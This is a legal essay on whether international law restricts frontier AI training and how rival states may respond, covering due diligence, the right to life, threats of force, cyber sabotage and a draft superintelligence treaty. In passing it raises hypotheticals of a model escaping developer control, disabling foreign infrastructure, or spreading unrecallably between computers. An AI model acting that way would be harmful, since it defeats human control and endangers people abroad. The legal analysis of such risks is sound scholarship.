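No treaty in force limits the training of frontier models, but this does not settle the dispute in A's favour. Under the *Lotus* presumption B needs a prohibitive rule, and that rule does not have to mention AI, just as a law against reckless driving applies to cars that went on sale after it was passed.

International courts often apply old rules to new things. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice observed that the UN Charter's provisions on force name no particular weapon and cover any use of force. Governments signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test, yet states generally accept that it covers nuclear attacks.

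The general rules won't stand aside while governments negotiate specific ones on AI, though A might argue that they should. Some governments had a stronger version of this argument in the climate case, because the treaties they relied on were already finished. They told the International Court of Justice that these treaties were careful compromises and had displaced the general law. The Court disagreed in its opinion of July 2025, holding that a specialised treaty displaces a general rule only if the two really conflict or the parties evidently meant it to.

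B still has to show that the general rule exists and is broad enough to cover what A is doing. If the judges cannot tell whether the rule covers it, they have not found a breach, so A wins. B's best candidates are the duty to prevent harm to other states, the right to life, and the ban on threatening force.

### From smelter fumes to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The smelter belonged to a private company, but Canada agreed to answer for it before an arbitral tribunal. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes "injury by fumes" in another state. The injury had to be serious, and the evidence clear and convincing. The tribunal let the smelter keep operating, but ordered limits on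 its emissions that varied with the weather and the season, and instruments to check them.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice said that a state must not *knowingly* let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The case concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors.

The two ideas later merged into a duty to protect the environment beyond a state's own borders. In paragraph 29 of the 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control "respect the environment of other States or of areas beyond national control". But it would not treat this duty as a ban on nuclear weapons, even though it accepted that using them could be a catastrophe for the environment. It did not believe that states had meant their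 environmental treaties to take away the right of self-defence. A state at war had to take the environment into account when judging what was necessary and proportionate, and that was all. (A is training its model in peacetime, so it can't borrow this answer.)

*Pulp Mills* (2010) is the best guide to how the duty applies to building something. Uruguay had authorised two large mills on a river it shared with Argentina. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment, and that it must assess a project's likely effects beforehand if the project may do significant harm across a border. Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising the mills before properly informing and negotiating with Argentina. But Argentina failed to prove that the working mill was polluting the river,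 and the Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it. The Court also rejected the argument that Uruguay could not build until the judges had ruled, so Argentina had a right to information and negotiations but could not veto the project.

The climate opinion of 2025 extended the duty to the whole planet. Some governments had argued that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to its neighbour, as at Trail. The International Court of Justice replied that its 1996 statement was already wider, and it applied the duty to greenhouse gases, which come from every country and mix in the atmosphere. This was only the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out. The judges also regarded the duty as one that each state owes to all the others, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*.

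### What a careful state has to do

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence, so A does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs. The International Court of Justice said that a state is responsible only if it failed to take the measures within its power to prevent the harm. If this duty applies to AI, a model could escape from A's data centre and do serious damage in B without A having broken the law.

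The climate opinion contains the Court's fullest account of what due diligence involves. Several of the elements translate quite easily to a training run:

- A must regulate, and must enforce its regulations. A licensing law that no inspector applies is not enough.
- This includes regulating private companies. The Court added that licences and subsidies for fossil fuels may form part of a state's wrongful conduct. By analogy, tax breaks for a data centre may be evidence that A was careless.
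- A must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. It can't protect itself by not asking.
- Rich and technically advanced states must do more than poor ones. This is bad news for the states with frontier developers, which would find it hard to plead that they lacked experts.
- A must assess the risks of a project that may cause significant harm, although it largely decides for itself what the assessment contains. Sometimes it must also notify and consult the states at risk.
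- Standards that bind nobody can still help to show what a careful state would do. B could cite the political declaration on military AI, for example, as evidence of what ordinary care requires.

How much care A owes depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can require a good deal of care. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility, likewise define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. They give no figure for "low", so a court would have to decide whether one chance in a thousand qualifies.

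Scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state for doing nothing. The Court agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". B could rely on this if A's government says it will regulate only once scientists agree that frontier models are dangerous. Still, the Court set a stringent standard for the climate partly because reports by the UN's climate panel had "indisputably established" the danger. The danger of losing control over AI is not indisputably established, so the judges might demand less of A.

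These duties do not normally stop the project. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, if A and B consult and fail to agree, A may go ahead as long as it takes B's interests into account. A may also withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets, which for a frontier model could be most of what B wants to know. A must still cooperate in good faith and tell B as much as it can.

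Due diligence implies an exception, though none of these cases applied it. If A has good evidence that a training run is likely to cause grave harm abroad, and no safeguard would reduce the danger enough, A can exercise due diligence only by refusing the licence. B would have to prove both conditions, and it is much harder to show that no safeguards could work than that a project lacks them.

### Does the duty cover harm from AI?

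Nearly everything since 1996 has been about the environment, which gives A an obvious defence. A court might hold that the duty covers smoke, effluent and greenhouse gases and nothing else. (It would then cover the emissions from A's power stations, but B could hardly use that to complain about what the model might do.)

The older cases support B. In *Corfu Channel*, mines in Albanian waters harmed ships and sailors rather than the environment. The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion that it had derived the environmental duty from a general principle against doing harm, found in that case. If the environmental duty is one part of a wider principle, the principle may also cover other kinds of harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also cover harm to "persons, property or the environment".

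But those articles apply only where an activity does harm through its *physical* consequences. The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of, say, one country's interest rates on another's economy. This limit matters a great deal for AI, because B may be afraid of several quite different things:

- A's model helps to design a pathogen during a laboratory test, and the pathogen leaks and kills people in B.
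- The model escapes its developers' control and disables the pumps at B's waterworks.
- The model works perfectly, and A's companies drive B's out of business.
- The model works perfectly, and A becomes so powerful that B must do as it is told.

The duty to prevent harm applies most easily to the pathogen. The waterworks are a harder case because the harm travels as data, but a flooded pumping station is a physical result, and it would be odd if the route alone put it outside the duty. The duty does not cover ordinary competition or A's greater power as such. No court has treated being weaker than a neighbour as a harm that the neighbour must prevent. The duty can therefore help B only if A loses control of the model or somebody misuses it across the border.

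A gets some support from governments' long disagreement over whether due diligence applies in cyberspace. The Netherlands, France and Germany think it does. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a rule, and pointed out that governments had chosen to express the idea as a voluntary norm. A can argue that if governments can't agree that a state must stop hackers from using its servers, they have hardly agreed on a duty to supervise AI training.

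The duty probably covers serious physical harm from a model that A's developers lose control of. *Corfu Channel* is not an environmental case, and it is hard to see why a state should have to control pollution from a chimney but not a machine that could do far more damage. However, no international court has ruled on the point, and the *Lotus* presumption resolves this kind of doubt in A's favour.

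The duty also gives Marques's argument about foreseeability the rule it lacked. Marques argues that if a state deploys AI-enabled cyber tools without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, the predictable harm should count as foreseeable, even if an outsider caused it by a well-known method such as feeding the system false data. Under a duty of care, the same reasoning extends to training, but only where the danger already exists at that stage.

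### Precaution and the right to life

A more ambitious argument comes from three law professors in Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contend that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many experts believe AI could destroy humanity. Others disagree, but nobody can rule it out.
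2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle began in environmental law but has spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. It is now a general principle of international law, and it covers AI.
4. The right to life obliges states not only to refrain from killing people but also to protect them from threats, including threats from private companies.
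5. Read together with the precautionary principle, the right to life requires protection even against grave threats whose probability nobody knows.
6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

The third step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues concede that the exact meaning of precaution is unclear, and they cite a scholar who thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment. They also discuss a milder reading, on which precaution justifies a state in regulating but does not require it to. On that reading, A may restrict its developers without waiting for proof, but need not. The public health examples don't settle the matter, because a trade treaty that lets governments restrict food before the science is complete gives them permission, and B needs to show an obligation.

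In its climate opinion, which came after the article, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules, and as part of due diligence. Precaution can therefore make an existing duty stricter. The Court did not use it to create a new duty, and whether precaution could ever do so remains disputed.

B may not need the third step, because the right to life alone supports much of B's argument. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, considers that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste tip and to a reservoir near people's homes. According to Druzin and colleagues, a state must have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such dangerous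 activities.

These precedents concern familiar hazards, though, such as exploding waste tips and flooding reservoirs. The most useful precedent for a slower and less certain threat is a 2022 case against Australia, in which the Committee considered dangers that rising seas would bring to the Torres Strait Islands in ten to fifteen years. But it found no violation of the right to life, mainly because there was still time to protect the islanders. A would argue that there is also still time to protect people from a superintelligence that does not exist yet. B could answer that a sea wall can be built late, whereas a model that escapes human control may be impossible to recover. This is a good answer if B can support it with evidence.

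It is also unclear whether A must protect the lives of people abroad. Druzin and colleagues rely on an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state may be responsible when activities on its territory cause environmental damage to people abroad. They think this clearly extends to AI. In the climate opinion, however, the International Court of Justice declined to decide when human rights treaties protect people outside a state's territory, since the answer depends on each treaty. B would have a harder case against the two leading AI powers. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so B would have to rely on the right to life as customary international law.

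Geography hardly matters for the danger that most concerns Druzin and colleagues, because a model that killed everyone would kill A's own citizens, to whom A owes the duty on any view. It becomes a problem for smaller disasters that strike only B.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't require A to stop, because Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form the regulation should take. They come closest to a ban when they argue that developers should have to prove their products safe, and that no state should allow an AI product onto the market until its possible harms are fully understood. Nobody fully understands today's models, so this rule would keep all of them off the market. But it would restrict sales, not training. It would also reverse the burden of proof, which the Court refused to do in *Pulp Mills* and which Druzin and colleagues admit does not yet have enough international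 support.

The climate opinion reverses the burden of proof in one limited case. The Court said that a state that is outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the "full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its customary duties. B would want A to bear the same burden. But the judges could measure outsiders against treaties that almost every country had joined, and no AI treaty yet provides such a standard.

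### When does a capability become a threat?

The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself. B could therefore argue that A is threatening force by building a model that could cripple B.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) explains that armed force involves using a weapon, possibly an AI-enabled one, with sufficiently serious effects. Crashing B's airliners by attacking its air traffic control would plainly qualify. A growing number of states would also include attacks that disable computer networks without physical damage, if the effects are comparable to a conventional attack's. Threatening to ruin B's software industry by selling better software would not qualify on either view.

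In paragraph 47 of its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that if it would be unlawful for a state to attack, it is also unlawful for that state to signal that it is ready to. Its examples were threatening force to take territory, or to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". The same rule applies whether the state would attack with missiles or a language model.

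A state that builds frontier AI and says nothing is a harder case. The Court did not regard possessing nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat in itself. In paragraph 48 it said that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible, so a nuclear power is always signalling something. But it did not conclude that deterrence is unlawful. A threat breaks the Charter only if the threatened force would be aggressive or otherwise contrary to the UN's purposes, or would be defensive but necessarily excessive.

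Under this test, silently building frontier AI is very hard to challenge as a threat. Possessing a warhead is not automatically a threat, even though a warhead has almost no use except as a weapon. A frontier model may be used mostly for civilian work, such as writing software and answering tax questions. B can infer from the model's abilities that A *could* attack, but it needs further evidence that A is signalling a readiness to do so.

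A's leaders can make a threat of force through what they announce. Suppose the president declares that as soon as the model is finished, A will use it to disable every rival's nuclear forces. Nobody has attacked A, so this would not be self-defence, and the training run makes the declaration much more alarming than it would be from a country with no data centres. B could fairly call it a threat of force even before the model exists. But the wrong would lie in the threat rather than in building the model, so A could withdraw the declaration and keep training.

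A defensive policy can also be unlawful if the response would necessarily be disproportionate. Suppose state A promises to answer any attack from state B by releasing an AI system that spreads from computer to computer and that A cannot recall. The system might shut down hospitals in B, and then in countries that had no part in the conflict. A could hardly use such a system proportionately, so the promise is probably an unlawful threat even though A would act only if attacked. If A could confine the system to B's military networks, the same promise might be lawful.

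Carelessness is not a threat of this kind. Even if a developer in A is about to lose control of a model and people in B are terrified, A is not signalling that it will use force.

### Two versions of State A

The *Lotus* presumption protects some states more than others, though it is usually stated as if it protected them all equally. We can see why by comparing two versions of A, each with a company training the same model for the same purpose.

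The careful A requires a licence for any large training run. Independent testers examine the model at intervals, and inspectors can stop the run if the model shows dangerous abilities that the company cannot contain. A has told B roughly what the risks are and has listened to B's objections, without handing over the model or its design.

In the careless version of A, government engineers have reported that the company lets the unfinished model run programs on the open internet, with no monitoring and no reliable way to shut it down. The ministers have read the report but do nothing because they fear a rival will finish first.

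B has almost no case against the careful A. If the duty to prevent harm applies to AI, this A is meeting it, and if the duty doesn't apply, A has little legal need to take these precautions. Its system of licences and supervision also looks much like the one that the right to life requires. B might still argue that the tests are too weak for such a dangerous project, but to win it would have to show that any competent regulator would have done more, not merely that the model had escaped. B might be left with ruined waterworks and no breach to complain of, which is harsh, but a duty of care doesn't provide a remedy for every loss.

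The careless A is in a much worse position because it knows about the danger, so it can't use Albania's defence that it was unaware of the mines. It also can't easily use the race as an excuse. In the climate case, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to every state even though no single state's emissions cause the damage. By the same reasoning, A must control its own developer even if others are being reckless too. The right to life supports the same conclusion, at least for dangers to A's own people, because A has not tried to supervise a hazard that its own engineers described.

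B may have a legal claim before any accident happens. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did it significant harm. If a similar duty covers AI, the careless A may already be in breach when the training run begins. But the Court thought it enough to declare that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully, and did not order it to remove the road.

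Under the threat rule, neither version of A threatens B just by training the model. If either did make a threat, the careful A's would probably be more credible, because it can control what it has built. A government can pass every inspection and still use the finished model to blackmail its neighbour.

The presumption therefore matters most to the careless A, whose defence depends on persuading a court of two things. The first is that the duty to prevent harm covers only the environment, or at least that nobody can be sure it goes further. The second is that the right to life does not yet require precautions against a danger experts dispute. The careful A can lose both arguments and still be acting lawfully. Even from the careless A, B can usually demand only a licence, proper tests and a warning. If A provides them, the company may go on training the model.

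## What may a rival state do about a lawful AI programme?

Suppose A is the careful state. It licenses and inspects its developer, has told B about the risks and threatens nobody. No treaty or Security Council decision limits its training runs. Its programme is therefore lawful, but B may still have good reason to be frightened, since a well-supervised project can fail and a successful one could leave B at A's mercy. B has no legal power to order A to stop, but it has several ways to respond.

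### Refusing to help

B's simplest option is to withhold what A needs. A is free to build its model, but nobody has to supply the parts. B can refuse to export chips, deny visas to A's engineers and stop A's companies from investing in B's. These measures break no general rule, so they are retorsion, and B needs no earlier wrong by A to justify them. B should be more careful with property that A's companies already own in B, since international law protects foreign property from seizure.

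In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another "longer than it sees fit to do so", unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The United States had ended its economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and, in May 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful individually but argued that together they amounted to unlawful intervention. The Court disagreed without giving reasons. If a superpower's general embargo on a small neighbour was not intervention, it is hard to see why refusing to sell one product would be, although A could argue that advanced chips are different if B controls an irreplaceable supply.

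The United States still lost on the embargo, because the embargo breached a 1956 treaty in which the two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce. Either could end the treaty only by giving a year's notice, but Washington imposed the embargo on the same day it gave notice. The treaty had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, but the International Court of Justice held that whether a measure was necessary was not for that party alone to judge. The court saw no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to essential US security interests by May 1985, after the United States had criticised the same policies for four years. The sugar cut and the end of aid did not breach the treaty.

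B should therefore check its treaties before it stops the shipments. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans, but a member may take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain situations, including trade that supplies a military establishment and emergencies in international relations. B has more discretion under this wording than the United States had under the 1956 treaty, but that discretion is limited. In 2019 a panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that the panel itself could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 China challenged the American controls on chip exports under the same rules.

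A might object that B is violating its right to develop AI. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asserted that every country has the right to choose its own path for developing AI and its own AI products, and that nobody should coerce it into taking sides. Even if that were already law, a right to choose AI products would not oblige anyone to sell them.

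The point about taking sides is more relevant when B asks a third country, C, to stop supplying A. C is as free as B to refuse to supply A, and states may coordinate their refusals. B may also tell C that it will lose access to B's technology if it keeps selling to A. That puts pressure on C, but on the reasoning in *Nicaragua* it probably isn't unlawful intervention unless B does more than withhold its own trade.

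A can reply in kind. If B needs A's minerals or medicines, A may stop selling them, subject to its treaties.

### Countermeasures without a wrong

B may not justify breaking an obligation to A as a countermeasure, because A has committed no wrong for B to respond to. If B suspends the landing rights that a treaty gives A's airlines, B is the only state that has broken the law, and A may take countermeasures against B.

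B might try to rely on a wrong that A has done to another state. The United States accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador, which, if true, could have been unlawful intervention. In paragraph 249, the International Court of Justice held that such intervention, even if proven, could have justified only proportionate countermeasures by its victims, El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica. It could not justify countermeasures by the United States, particularly forcible ones. The Court had already said in paragraph 211 that states have no right of collective armed response to acts that fall short of an armed attack.

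The law may be moving towards allowing countermeasures by states that are not injured. In 2001 the International Law Commission left open whether such states may take countermeasures when another state breaches an obligation owed to all states. Estonia said in 2019 that other states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation, while France said the same year that they may not. But even Estonia's view requires a victim of an unlawful act, so it would not permit countermeasures against A, which has wronged nobody.

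### Can B rely on *Lotus* too?

B's lawyers might try to argue that if A may train its model because no rule forbids it, B may sabotage the training because no rule forbids that either.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, make a serious argument of this sort in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which summarises a chapter they published in 2024. They ask whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data that China uses to develop AI. They think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an armed attack or a use of force, and they find that in most cases it is not unlawful intervention. That rules out self-defence and, ordinarily, countermeasures. But they can find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, any more than espionage, and conclude that some carefully limited operations would be lawful. (They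 add that they are not advocating any.)

The method is fair, because A, as the accuser, has to identify a rule that B broke. But that rule need not be specifically about sabotage. Poisoning an ambassador, for example, is unlawful under more general rules, even though no special rule prohibits it.

The ban on force is the most obvious rule that a rival state might break. If state B wrecks state A's data centre, it has very probably used force, whether with missiles or with code. Corn and Jensen explain that force is lawful only if A consents, the Security Council authorises it, or B is acting in self-defence.

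*Lotus* is also a problem for B. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it, so B would need such a rule to send agents into A to disable the computers. A needs no permissive rule to run them, because it is acting on its own territory.

A rival state is also bound by the ban on intervention. In paragraph 205 of *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice defined prohibited intervention as coercion on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its foreign policy and its choice of political, economic and social system. The Court found in paragraph 241 that the United States had backed the *contras* to coerce Nicaragua on such matters. It did not need to decide whether the United States wanted to overthrow the government or only to change its policies. In paragraph 242 it held that giving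 the rebels money, training, weapons, intelligence and logistic support clearly breached the ban.

If A's programme breaks no rule, it is hard to see what else would prevent A from deciding freely whether to develop AI. If its model is an armament, A can also cite the armaments statement. A is better protected against coercion when it has a stronger case that the programme is lawful.

A's liberty to build frontier AI does not give it a right to succeed. Two fishermen may both be free to fish in a lake, and either may catch every fish before the other gets there, but neither may sink the other's boat. Similarly, B may outbid A for chips, hire away its engineers and build a better model first, and A has no complaint. But other rules protect A while it uses its liberty, and sabotage is lawful only if none of them prohibits it.

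### Interference from a distance

The hardest case is one in which nobody crosses the border. Suppose B's officials, in their own capital, interfere with A's training run through a computer network. There is no physical damage or injury, but the model turns out worse than it should have. Have they exercised B's power in A's territory?

Governments disagree, and Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts their positions into three camps:

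- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state violates its sovereignty, whatever the effects. On this view B broke the law when it got in.
- Most Western states accept that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, but require physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. So does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a handbook by legal experts. B may escape, because it is debatable whether a model that runs but performs badly has lost functionality, and A might not be able to prove the harm for months or years.
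- Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty has yet formed in cyberspace, and relies on the ban on intervention. The United States has avoided taking a clear position. On Britain's view, A would have to show coercion.

Coercion is hard to show if A doesn't know anything has happened. Kurosaki argues that secretly corrupting a model's training does not deprive a government of its freedom to choose a policy, so it falls outside the ban on intervention even as Britain reads it. But one could also say that A chose to have a capable model and B stopped it from getting one. Corn and Jensen allow for this, since they think an operation may be coercive if it is meant to deprive a state of a protected prerogative. The Court in *Nicaragua* didn't have to settle this, because arming rebels is coercive on any definition.

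The dispute over sovereignty determines which half of *Lotus* applies. If remote interference is an exercise of power in A's territory, B needs a permissive rule, and it doesn't have one. Otherwise, A must identify a rule prohibiting the interference, and any doubt about whether one exists favours B. The presumption that protected A's training run would then protect B's interference with it, at least where B uses no force and coerces nobody. But Serdy's warning also applies to B, so the lack of a rule against hacking as such does not excuse B if the operation breaches another obligation.

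Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict French view, partly because of AI. Governments that wanted latitude for their own spies now have AI systems they want to protect. The United States has treated the weights of advanced models as important enough for export controls, and Britain calls its AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. But if a rival secretly copied an American model's weights, the model would go on working normally, and Washington would have no clear basis for calling the theft a breach or for taking countermeasures. It would be left with retorsion or a plea of necessity. A government that defends B's operation today may therefore have no legal complaint when someone does the same to it.

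States' long history of secret sabotage gives B poor evidence that sabotage is lawful. States hack one another constantly but usually deny it, and Kurosaki points out that under the reasoning in *Nicaragua* a breach weakens a customary rule only if the state claims it was entitled to act as it did.

Still, it is too early to say that the strict view has won. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, New Zealand stated in 2025 that territorial sovereignty does not prohibit every unauthorised intrusion into a foreign system, and that states may take necessary and minimally destructive measures against malicious cyber actors. That permission wouldn't cover B's operation, since training a model is not malicious cyber activity. At about the same time, Thailand and South Korea published positions that apply sovereignty fully in cyberspace.

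In July 2026 governments discussed the subject at a new permanent UN forum on cyber security. The European Union said that more than 100 states had published their views, individually or collectively, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Yet Switzerland, speaking for more than thirty states, said that important questions remained open on topics including sovereignty and intervention. Those states included France, which leads the strict camp.

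The line between sabotage and force is also unsettled. An earlier UN working group negotiated for five years, and its final report in July 2025 reaffirmed the existing rules without adding new ones. According to a commentary in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force was removed after objections.

So neither side can be sure whether quiet, non-destructive interference is lawful. The uncertainty is more dangerous for B, which would be acting on its own reading of the law. If that reading is wrong, B has committed the earlier wrong that A would need to justify countermeasures. B may even have used force if it misjudges the technology and the data centre burns down.

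### Self-defence, necessity and the Security Council

B has a few stronger options that do not require A's programme to be unlawful, but each has strict conditions.

B may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence if A launches an armed attack. Many governments accept that B may also act when an attack is imminent. If A used its finished model to crash B's airliners, B could probably strike the data centre running the attack. The training run is not itself an attack, and B would struggle to call an attack imminent while the model is unfinished and nobody has decided to use it. The United States argued in the case of Iran that a state may have to act at its last real chance. That argument would help B if it became accepted law, but it concerned an openly hostile country that the United States said it was already fighting.

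A plea of self-defence can also fail because the force came too late. The International Court of Justice found that the American measures against Nicaragua were unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador's army had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. If A's attack is over and the danger has passed, B cannot use it to justify destroying A's AI industry.

A plea of necessity could excuse a breach by B that fell short of force, if the breach was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The best guide to what counts as imminent is the Court's 1997 judgment about dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project with Czechoslovakia because it feared for its drinking water and the environment. The Court accepted that a peril can be imminent even if it lies far in the future, as long as it is certain and inevitable. But it found the dangers Hungary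 described too uncertain, and thought Hungary could have dealt with them by other means.

This helps B in principle, because B wouldn't have to wait until A's model was about to escape. In practice, few experts would call a catastrophe from one training run certain and inevitable. A would also ask whether B had tried negotiation and export controls, and whether B had helped cause the peril by racing to build its own model. Even if the plea succeeded, B might have to compensate A for its losses.

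The Security Council has the most freedom. It can act against any threat to the peace, whether or not a state has broken the law. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, although nobody thought the outbreak meant that Liberia had broken the law. The Council could therefore order A to halt a lawful programme, impose sanctions, or authorise force. But it would need nine votes out of fifteen, and A or one of its allies may well hold a veto.

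### Deterrence by sabotage

B's legal options look modest compared with what some strategists expect states to do. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will act to stop a rival from racing for dominance through AI. They expect states to disable threatening projects, by means ranging from covert interference to attacks on data centres, and think that fear of this will deter all sides from such a race. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and maintain that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

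Mutual sabotage is mainly a prediction about how states will behave, not a claim about their legal rights. It could be right even if every act of sabotage is illegal, because governments that fear for their survival may accept the legal risk. Barnett and Scher, who discuss mutual sabotage as one possible future, cite American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's.

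But the law still affects how well such a system could work, because deterrence depends on threats. Under the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, a state may not threaten force that it would be unlawful to use. If B announces that it will bomb A's data centre unless A abandons a lawful training run, B has probably broken the UN Charter even if it never attacks.

Threats of milder sabotage are not threats of force, but they may still be unlawful intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to disable the other's projects to be common knowledge, with clear steps of escalation, so that nobody misreads an attack. Making the deterrent clearer also makes it easier for A to show coercion. Secret interference is hard to call coercive because A's government doesn't know about it, whereas a public warning that B will ruin A's project unless A changes course is an open attempt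 to dictate A's choice.

The proposal also relies on each state's own judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. This may well be an accurate forecast, but as a legal standard it would let the most easily alarmed government decide which projects may continue.

Other parts of their plan raise no such difficulty. States may build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people, and they may agree to inspect each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear deterrence also had to be deliberately maintained, including through the 1972 treaty that limited US and Soviet missile defences. Barnett and Scher would prefer an agreed halt. They think a standoff would probably be safer than an arms race, but that somebody could still build a misaligned AI, one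 whose goals conflict with what people want.

### What a treaty could change

A draft of such an agreement already exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

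Article XII of the draft, on "Protective Actions", applies when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. A party may then take necessary and proportionate steps to stop the attempt, including cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is doing and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change the regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions or treat it as aggression. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards.

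If A joined the treaty, a training run above the limit would breach an obligation to B, so B could take ordinary countermeasures without needing Article XII. A would also have consented in advance to stronger measures, and consent can make an otherwise unlawful use of force lawful. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can sign away its protection against force, and whether its consent still counts if it objects at the time of the attack. The UN Charter also prevails over any conflicting treaty.

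The article expressly covers states that have not joined the treaty, but if A stays out, the treaty cannot take away A's rights, because A never consented to it. Even if B and forty other parties promise one another not to call an attack on A aggression, A may still call it an armed attack and defend itself. The parties also cannot give one another a right against A that none of them had before.

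Scher and colleagues seem to anticipate this, because the draft also relies on self-defence, which it says may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. But whether B may strike A's data centre in self-defence doesn't depend on the treaty, which can't create that right if B lacks it. At most, the treaty would put a large group of states on record as supporting a wider view of self-defence, which might eventually help to change the law.

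The precedents the draft cites don't fill the gap either. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use sabotage or force to stop weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The draft also cites resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the authority for those sanctions came from the Security Council, not from the remaining parties to the treaty.

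The draft treats a state that leaves much like one that never joined. A departing state must give twelve months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time, and remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. The legal case for this is stronger than for a state that never joined, because a former member once accepted the clause, and the law of treaties allows parties to agree that some terms will outlast a withdrawal. These terms give a suspicious government a reason never to join, although in return the draft lets members keep using their AI chips under supervision.

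The surest way to bind states outside the treaty would be a Security Council decision. The United States and China are permanent members, so if they agreed on the treaty, the decision would need only seven more votes, provided Britain, France and Russia did not veto it. State A would then have to comply even if it had never signed the treaty.
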